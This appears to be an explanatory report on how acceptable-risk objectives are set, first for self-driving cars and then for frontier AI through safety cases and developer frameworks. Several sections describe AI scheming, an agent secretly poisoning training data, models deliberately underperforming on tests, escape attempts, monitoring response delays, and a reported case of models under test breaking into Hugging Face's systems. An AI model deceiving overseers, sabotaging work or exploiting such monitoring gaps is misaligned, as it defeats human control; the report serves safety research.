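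Waymo has driven almost that far, with roughly 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026. But the bound allows no deaths, and it shows only that a fleet is no worse than average. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had three or four over Waymo's total mileage. The difference between four and one could easily be luck. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, it would need about 1.7 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads.

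The mileage is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in five urban areas. It can't yet show whether the cars kill fewer people, and it doesn't rule out a rare fault that affects every car at once. Waymo's benchmarks also exclude freeways. The record spans many versions of the software, and *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that one bad update could undo a balance that earlier versions achieved.

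### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law sets a safety standard for self-driving vehicles above that of the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, allows the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" by itself. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles to guide that decision, with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them.

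Courts already judge human drivers by this standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department explains that the standard is higher than average driving because the average includes drivers who have the skill to drive well but are careless, distracted or drunk.

The department published a draft statement in June 2026. Its consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets the minimum standard as equivalence to careful and competent human drivers, though the Act would permit a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation with nearly the same wording, and that it would delay the benefits. Some respondents thought that matching human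 drivers was not ambitious enough for machines that never get tired.

Ten principles describe how the vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, interact safely with emergency services and stay within the limits of its design. It should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, a requirement that would exclude the technology Koopman and Widen imagine. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

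The draft contains no numerical target. The department considered one, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but concluded that British trials would be too small to test it for some years. Some local collision records are also unreliable, and collision statistics become available only after the decision to authorise.

The department expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This could be false. A driving examiner can learn a lot about a person in under an hour because people who handle ordinary traffic well can usually also recognise a fallen tree or a child in fancy dress, but a learned system may drive well for weeks and then fail at something no person would find difficult. The Act provides a partial check by requiring ministers to report each year on how authorised vehicles have performed.

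### Koopman's objection to averages

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, don't think lower average risk is sufficient, partly because a system could achieve it and still drive negligently. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that this prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall. They believe people would still regard the risk as unreasonable, and that if such a car hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected, its maker could be liable for negligent driving. A human driver in the same position could not escape blame by citing years of safe driving.

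The other part concerns who bears the risk. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Many of the robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, which protected the car and its passengers but could delay help for somebody else. Eleven of the 74 incidents were around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. None definitely led to an injury, so they would not appear in a comparison of injury crashes. Robotaxis that were as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths if they attracted passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

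Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. Positive risk balance could be one of them. Others might limit how much risk a particular group faces, or prohibit a particular behaviour regardless of its effect on total risk.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo reply that totals versus individual behaviour is a false choice, and that the company has long used both. Its criteria on traffic rules, vulnerable road users and stranded cars do address much of what Koopman and Widen describe. But the researchers thereby concede the pair's main point, since a company that checks such things separately has accepted that a good average is not enough. Because Waymo hasn't published its targets, the reply also doesn't show how much these criteria affect its deployment decisions.

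Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had: 93% fewer with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. By these figures, its cars have not made the streets more dangerous for people outside cars. The smallest significant reduction was in rear-end crashes, at 48%. IIHS found that Waymo cars run into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do, so most of the remaining rear-end crashes are probably other drivers hitting a Waymo.

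A more general reply is that people will die if constraints delay a technology that saves lives. This argument is stronger for some constraints than for others. Teaching a car to stop at stop signs and make way for fire engines is unlikely to take years, but proving that no neighbourhood bears more than its share of the risk might. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some constraints could reduce overall safety. Their definition takes the constraints from "stakeholder requirements", so somebody must still decide which stakeholders count and what to do when firefighters, passengers and pedestrians want different things.

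### From a system objective to a target for a learned component

All these objectives apply to a whole vehicle or fleet, but engineers also need to know how good each part must be. If a part learns from data, such as the software that recognises pedestrians, they can't write out its correct behaviour line by line. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) offers a method for deciding how good such a part must be, with safety case patterns in GSN.

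AMLAS has six stages. Engineers first decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the learned component. They turn these into requirements on the component, then collect suitable data, train the model, test it on data not used in training, and finally test it inside the complete system. Each stage produces its own argument. As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, the requirements on the component always concern its performance (how often it is right) and its robustness (whether it stays right as conditions change).

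In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. They deliberately kept its operating conditions very simple, but the method still required 34 items of evidence.

A hypothetical example shows how a target for a system like this might arise. Suppose the objective is that a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour fails to brake in time for at most one in 10,000 pedestrians standing in its path. With a short delay and firm braking, the car needs about 18 metres to stop. Its camera takes ten pictures a second, so it takes five while the car covers the seven metres before it is 18 metres from the pedestrian. To avoid braking for shadows, the car brakes only if the software finds a pedestrian in at least three of those five pictures.

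Let m be the probability that the software misses the pedestrian in one picture. If misses are independent, the probability of at least three misses in five is

10m³(1 − m)² + 5m⁴(1 − m) + m⁵ ≈ 10m³.

At m = 2%, this is about 0.8 in 10,000, which meets the objective. The performance requirement is therefore that the software find pedestrians 18 to 25 metres away in at least 98% of pictures. An engineer can measure that in an afternoon with a good set of test images.

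But misses are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one picture usually hides them in the next. Suppose the software can't recognise one pedestrian in 1,000 at all, perhaps because they are using a wheelchair or carrying a large box. The miss rate per picture rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the car fails to brake for at least ten times as many people as the objective allows. The robustness requirement addresses this because the software must perform adequately for every relevant posture, size, type of clothing and level of light, rather than on average. Engineers need to test whole encounters as well as single pictures.

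Another requirement must limit false detections, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. This may be the harder requirement to support with simulated images. Borg and colleagues found that artificial training data were least valid as examples of scenes without pedestrians, presumably because real streets contain far more odd objects than a simulator.

AMLAS takes the system's requirement as its starting point, so it can't show that one failure in 10,000 is acceptable, and it doesn't cover whether the people in wheelchairs should bear the remaining risk. In 2025, Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York addressed such questions in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and the trade-offs between them. An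 integrated one connects those concerns to the technical claims, so a reader can trace a promise of fairness to the test results that support it. A grounded one follows established safety practice, including considering context and matching effort to the level of risk.

The braking system would meet a purely risk-based objective once the total number of pedestrians it missed was low enough. Under the BIG argument, the developer would also have to justify how those misses were distributed among pedestrians. Collecting more pictures of wheelchair users might correct the imbalance, but it would mean filming more disabled people in the street, which the developer would also have to justify.

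## What objectives have researchers proposed for frontier AI models?

Researchers have mostly proposed objectives that limit the worst harm a frontier AI model may cause, whatever people use it for. They take this approach because the same model may write letters, repair software and answer questions about viruses, and its developer can't list everything people will do with it. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, has one job, so engineers can work out how accurate its software must be from the braking the car needs.

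Buhl and colleagues give one of the few numerical objectives as an example, a probability below 10⁻⁷ a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They don't recommend it, and adopting it would involve some debatable choices. The limit excludes smaller events even if they add up to as many deaths, such as 1,000 events that kill one person each, and it counts an event that kills a million people the same as one that kills 1,000. It also covers only deaths, although the paper's definition of catastrophic risk includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage and serious disruption to the political order.

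Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad statements, as well as objectives that cover only a few kinds of danger. Early cases may also use a proxy objective, which limits something related to risk instead of risk itself. The usual proxy is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Later objectives should more often be numerical and based directly on risk, with separate limits for particular dangers, as in nuclear energy. The limit of 10⁻⁷ belongs to this later stage.

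### Working back from unacceptable outcomes

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that starts from the outcomes a developer must prevent. The objective is to keep the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1%. For a one-year period, this limit is 10,000 times the one in Buhl and colleagues' example. Both figures are illustrations, so the two groups don't necessarily disagree, but the gap shows how far researchers were from a common standard. Clymer and colleagues also want lower limits for worse outcomes, so they would tolerate a much smaller chance of humanity permanently losing power to AI than of an accident that kills 100 people.

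The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including the models, the software that monitors them and the staff who review their output. It then replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with concrete claims, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will never leave the company's servers. Next, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the weights. It divides the system into subsystems, such as one AI agent together with the program that checks its output, and estimates the risk from each subsystem acting alone. Finally, it considers what subsystems could do together. Thousands of agents might misbehave at once, before the developer could react, or combine their knowledge to do something that none could do alone.

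Adding up the risk from many copies of a model is complicated because the developer can respond to failed attempts. Suppose it will withdraw every copy as soon as it catches one making a competent attempt at catastrophe. There is a 5% chance that any copy makes such an attempt during the deployment. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the copies keep trying, the probability that one succeeds before the developer catches one is

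0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%.

Multiplying by 5% gives about 0.1%, roughly the limit in Clymer and colleagues' example. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. But a model that fails unnoticed may learn about the safeguards and do better next time, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the model practise before testers measure its success rate.

### Different arguments for the same objective

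Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of argument by imagining a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk. For AI, the claim is that the model couldn't cause the unacceptable outcome even if its developer removed every restriction. Tests of dangerous capabilities can support this claim, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think a model able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

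In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. For a model, the developer must show that its good behaviour in tests will continue in use, including on rare inputs. The developer must also rule out that the model is behaving well only until it gets a better opportunity to misbehave. In a deference argument, the diamond's owner hires a security firm and trusts the manager's word that the diamond is safe. The developer likewise relies on AI advisors' judgment that the system is safe, after showing that the advisors are honest and at least as reliable as human decision-makers. Developers can also argue that safeguards around a capable model, such as monitoring, prevent it from causing harm.

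The limit of 0.1% stays the same whichever argument the developer uses. If a new model is too capable for an inability argument, the developer can try another argument without relaxing the objective. If the objective were instead to keep the model below a capability threshold, any model above the threshold would fail, however good its safeguards were.

In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considered capability tests sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause them. It thought that much more capable models might need other kinds of evidence, and that nobody could yet write a full safety case for them. AISI therefore planned to produce sketches, which set out a safety argument in detail but assume the results of some future experiments.

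### How close do published arguments come to "safe enough to deploy"?

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument about cyberattacks. Their top-level claim is "there is no unacceptable cyber risk". They set no numerical limit because they thought that nobody could yet reliably check a model against one, and that linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the methods had. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable given a model's benefits.

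The template covers new forms of attack by requiring the developer to watch for them after release. For familiar attacks, the developer describes scenarios that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker has some technical training but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, and the target is critical infrastructure, such as a power supply. The developer claims that the model can't make this person as effective as someone with one to three years of professional experience. To test this, evaluators give the model security puzzles in which it must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest scenarios because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

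Even if this argument succeeded, it would cover only one kind of danger. Goemans and colleagues present it as supporting a broader claim that the model is safe overall, which they leave outside their template. That claim would need similar arguments about weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It would also need evidence that the developer had identified every major kind of risk and that the acceptable risks didn't add up to an unacceptable total. They also acknowledge a gap in the cyber argument itself, since a model that makes nobody more skilled might still let existing criminals attack more often or on a larger scale.

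In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), from Apollo Research and other organisations, consider an AI system that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They call this scheming, and divide the probability that it causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(outcome, if it schemes).

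A developer can argue that any of these is low. Balesni and colleagues find the formula useful for organising an argument, but think that numbers produced with the methods available at the time would very likely be badly calibrated.

Balesni and colleagues use the example of an imaginary agent that an AI company uses internally to prepare training data for other models. A limited number of employees can use the agent, and it doesn't have unrestricted internet access. The top-level claim is "Deployment of the agent does not pose unacceptable risk within its 1 year lifetime." They develop the argument for only one threat, data poisoning, in which the agent would secretly alter the training data so that later models misbehaved, for example by redirecting payments. The claim for this threat is "Data poisoning due to this deployment is unlikely within its 1 year lifetime." The agent can reason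 about scheming and succeeds in about half of the tests that instruct it to carry out this attack, so the developer can't argue that the agent is incapable of it. The developer instead relies on safeguards that would let about 0.75% of attacks succeed.

That figure is the chance of success if the agent attacks, so it isn't a yearly probability of harm. The assessor in the example accepts 0.75% without deriving it from an objective. Balesni and colleagues reach the top-level claim by reasoning that the overall risk is acceptable if each identified risk is acceptable. The control-system argument in GSN failed at the same step, because there may be unidentified threats and small risks can add up.

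The developer also has supporting evidence that the agent is unlikely to attack at all, from tests in 1,000 realistic situations that offer tempting opportunities to misbehave. But Balesni and colleagues warn that a scheming system might take only one good opportunity in 10,000. Such a system would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave about ten times in 100,000 real opportunities. Scheming could also do harm during training or testing, before any decision about deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that older industries cover this period by maintaining a safety case from the start of development until decommissioning.

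AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) presents a trustworthiness argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The top-level claim is that the agent won't take actions on its own that could lead to extremely serious harm, even though it is able to. The main concern is that it might sabotage research by reporting false results, so the company trains it through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate requires it to be mostly honest, continued training keeps it honest, and the company's work can tolerate a few errors.

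"Mostly honest" is enough only where no single lie could cause a disaster, so the argument would not apply to an agent that controlled a power station. A full safety case would also have to address people who deliberately misuse the agent. The researchers judge that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it.

### Dividing a yearly limit among several dangers

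All these arguments need a way to combine individual risks into a total. Suppose a regulator adopts the limit of 10⁻⁷ a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people, and divides it as follows.

| Danger | Share of the yearly limit |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Loss of control | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cyberattacks | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Everything else, including dangers nobody has identified | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

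The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if each risk is below its share, the total must be below 10⁻⁷, even if the dangers are connected. A model that escapes control and then launches a cyberattack might count in two rows, which would make the estimate too high. Omitting a danger would make it too low, which is why the table needs the last row. That row's share is the hardest to defend, because nobody can test a model for a danger they haven't thought of. The mathematics doesn't determine the size of the shares, and a regulator might give more to dangers that are expensive to reduce.

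Now suppose that a developer has tested a model with Goemans and colleagues' template and found it below the capability threshold for cyberattacks. Before concluding that the model stays within its share of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the developer must show that:

1. The testers drew out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and extra training, and the model didn't deliberately do badly.
2. A low score on the puzzles means that the model would be of little help in a real attack, and the testers set the pass mark by finding out how well people of known skill perform.
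3. The scenarios cover every important way the model could contribute, including more frequent attacks by people who are already skilled.
4. The model will stay below the threshold all year, despite new tools, better prompts and further training.
5. While the model is below the threshold, the probability that it causes a cyberattack killing 1,000 people is less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

Most of these points come from Goemans and colleagues or from Clymer and colleagues, who describe a similar chain. The claim about deaths is different because it turns a statement about ability into one about risk, and no test of the model alone can establish it. It also depends on how many people attempt such attacks, how well the targets are defended and how often a successful attack would be that deadly. If 1,000 people a year tried, their average chance of succeeding because of the model would have to be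 less than 1 in 50 billion. If only ten tried, the limit would be 1 in 500 million, even though the model's test score would be the same.

Dividing the limit is relatively simple here because every row counts the same harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) ask how to combine deaths with economic losses, discrimination and a decline in public trust. Risk managers in other fields sometimes use a weighted sum, or allow a reduction in one risk to compensate for an increase in another, but Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods suit frontier AI. They also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under the limit in the table, it need not, because a model could exceed its share for cyberattacks and still meet the total if its other risks were low enough. To prevent such trade-offs,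 a regulator would have to make each share a separate limit.

### Should the objective limit risk or capability?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold is more principled because it defines how much harm is too much, which is what the decision is about. It also allows comparison with other industries. The main argument for a capability threshold is that developers can check it more reliably, since they can test a model's abilities before release but have to estimate how people will use them.

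Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Companies would first decide how much risk is too much, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. Developers could then argue the link between capability and risk when they set a threshold, rather than for every model. They would still have to revisit that argument, because a given level of capability would become less dangerous if power grid operators fixed security flaws more quickly, and more dangerous if more criminals began using AI.

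Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often ignoring such outside conditions. A threshold may show that harm is possible without showing how likely or severe it is, so developers struggle to justify a particular safeguard. Some harms also have little to do with capability. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate against women without being especially capable, and a capability threshold wouldn't reveal this.

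Developers can keep a capability threshold connected to safety by recording the argument behind it. In a short example, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a system is probably safe if it can't copy itself and survive on the internet without help, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors it well enough. Under a rule based on this argument, a developer whose model gained this ability could still deploy it, but would have to secure its weights and monitor it. If someone later found that the monitoring didn't work, the written argument would make clear why the rule no longer protected anyone.

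### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and in some baseline situation without it. This makes sense because, if criminals can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, withholding a new model may protect nobody while denying everyone else its benefits.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several that developers use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If a new model may carry up to 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available, then after 25 releases at that limit, the newest model would carry almost eleven times the original risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite Alaga and Chen (2025), who warn of this "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises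 unnoticed.

Two companies with equally dangerous models can also each argue, perhaps correctly, that their own model adds almost no risk because the other is available. Withdrawing both models might still reduce risk a great deal, even if withdrawing only one would have little effect. European railways guard against part of this problem by requiring that the system used for comparison has proved acceptably safe in use. A rival's AI model may have been on the market for only a few weeks, and its availability doesn't show that anyone judged its risk acceptable.

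A baseline can also change without anyone rewriting the objective. Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring how well people perform using only internet search, but their definition of the inexperienced attacker includes access to commercial AI models. As those models improve, this attacker becomes more capable before the new model is released. Testers who used the definition as the baseline would find that the new model made less difference.

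An absolute limit doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because someone has to define "causing" an event. Clymer and colleagues say an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. Under that definition, a developer might argue that its model didn't cause an attack because the attackers would otherwise have used a competitor's model. One remedy is to set the baseline at a date before any such model was available. Another is to limit the total risk from all models, but then someone has to divide that limit among companies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for arguments about marginal risk and about meeting a threshold, but a marginal risk template still needs a suitable baseline.

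### Proposals for intolerable risk

In 2025, several groups tried to define more precisely when risk from AI becomes intolerable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal by Raman and colleagues that includes thresholds for deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. It is much broader than a limit on disasters that kill 1,000 people. Caputo and colleagues proposed numerical tiers of risk, which would let developers define capability thresholds by how much harm they expect.

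Such proposals need a way to estimate risk from an AI model's capabilities. A method by Murray and colleagues, also from 2025, breaks a harmful scenario into steps and estimates how likely each would be without AI. It then uses test results to help estimate how much an AI model changes each step, and combines the steps into an overall risk estimate. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk.

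Suppose a criminal group must complete three steps to extort money from a small company, with success rates of 20%, 30% and 50%. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance that an attempt succeeds. If AI raises the first two rates to 40% and 45%, the chance triples to 9%. If it also lets the group make twice as many attempts, the expected number of successful attacks rises sixfold. A capability threshold based only on skill would not account for the doubling of attempts.

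The method is most convincing for common crimes, because investigators can compare its estimates with what happens. Loss of control has no similar record, so the estimates depend much more on expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They also cite Yeung (2025), who sees serious conceptual and practical difficulties in translating harms such as discrimination into the language of risk management.

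Better risk estimates wouldn't settle how much risk people should have to accept. In work that Ziosi and colleagues review, Choi and Rogers propose asking the public, while Schuett and colleagues suggest panels that represent several groups with a stake in the decision.

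## What standards of acceptable risk do AI developers and laws now set?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly relied on capability thresholds and the judgement of senior staff to define when a model is safe enough. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must reduce the risk to a level it describes in words such as "acceptable", not as a probability. Laws in California and the European Union require large developers to explain how they decide what risk is acceptable, but developers set the level themselves.

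### What does "sufficiently minimize" mean?

In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises to release its most capable models only once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training create a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards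 before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

Evaluators can try to measure whether a model helps a novice, but they can't measure whether a risk is "sufficiently" small until someone says how small that is. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing severe harm within a year, and its safeguards prevent 99% of that risk. The remaining chance is 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the limit in Clymer and colleagues' example and 1,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues'. Two reviewers, each using a different one of these limits, could therefore agree on every fact about the model, apply OpenAI's wording in good faith, and still disagree about whether the risk is small enough.

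At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". The company's leaders decide whether to accept the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

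OpenAI partly avoids the problem of a rising baseline because its High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Better models from competitors therefore don't make a new one look safer. But OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". These conditions slow a race to weaken safeguards, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

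### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The equivalent policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave similar room for judgement. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies, quotes Anthropic as promising an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case would identify the most immediate risks and explain "how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". This is very close to a safety case, with "acceptable levels" as its objective. High-risk cases would go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors.

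Google DeepMind introduced its "critical capability levels" in 2024. *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that they covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company planned to retest its models after every sixfold increase in computing power or three months of further training. Under the 2025 version of the framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council must review and approve the response plan.

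Developers also used to agree more on when to stop. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Its decision to continue developing a model can therefore depend on how advanced its rivals are, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

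### Astra and the missing "Critical" standard

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different model it had not yet released, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had set the threshold but had not yet defined which safeguards and controls would be sufficient above it.

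OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also set stricter rules for isolating models from the internet and the company's other networks. Some Astra training and testing met the new rules and continued, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

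On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The threshold did cause OpenAI to slow down before there was proof that Astra had crossed it. But the company was still defining its requirements when it already had a valuable model that would have to meet them, which is when a developer is most tempted to choose a standard its system can pass.

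In August, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (The Free Press Journal) both described this as a rewrite. The new version does not appear to have come out by the end of November, so the April 2025 wording was apparently still in force. On 5 November, OpenAI rated another model as Critical under its safety framework, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (CNA). Later that month, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) still described the Preparedness Framework as the basis of OpenAI's testing.

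### Safety cases for training

The Hugging Face breach happened before release, so an objective for deployment would have come too late to prevent it. At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before reinforcement learning begins. They cover only this kind of training, not the model's later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

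The guidelines are most specific about who can stop a training run. They recommend that several senior leaders review the safety case, each with a veto. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

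Giving several reviewers a veto is better than giving it to one. If three reviewers each had an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The real figure would probably be worse, because the reviewers would read the same document and work for the same company. Reviewers would also need to know when to use their veto. OpenAI recommends thresholds that would block a run if a model too often recognises that it is being tested, but The Indian Express reports no values for these thresholds and no limit on the probability of harm.

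In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the decision does not rest with a single level of management. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, which can omit a hazard just as a goal structure can. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a model that tried to escape 100 times and succeeded once would have the same record as one that tried once and succeeded.

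### Reviews at each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI extended this approach to the rest of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to everyone else. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model during research, when the company is least sure how the model will behave. As the model gains more access to the outside world, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

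At each stage, the reviewers consider whether the protections together are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Considering access is useful because a model that is safe in a sealed environment may not be safe with an employee's email account. But the reviewers must still judge what is sufficient without a stated limit. The approval process is also looser than the vetoes in the September guidelines. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the board's safety committee may oversee them.

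OpenAI gives figures for how fast it should respond to worrying activity. In August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting such activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI had built a "control room" that can stop a model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

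An outsider with access could check these figures. But they are requirements for a safeguard, and OpenAI has not shown how much risk remains when it meets them. If the August targets still apply, up to an hour could pass between detection and the decision to pause, so the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total delay. An hour may be short enough to stop a slow intrusion but too long if an agent can copy stolen data in a few minutes.

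Outsiders now examine part of this process. In September, OpenAI said that third parties would assess its safety cases for training, internal deployment and external deployment, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

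- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not lead it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so during internal use.
- If it did, its reasoning would be detectable.

A safety case needs claims like these, but they would not be enough to justify a public release. A model might behave well in training, tests and internal use, then try to disable a customer's security software in a situation its testers had not created. Its reasoning might be detectable, but this would help only if someone detected it before the damage was done.

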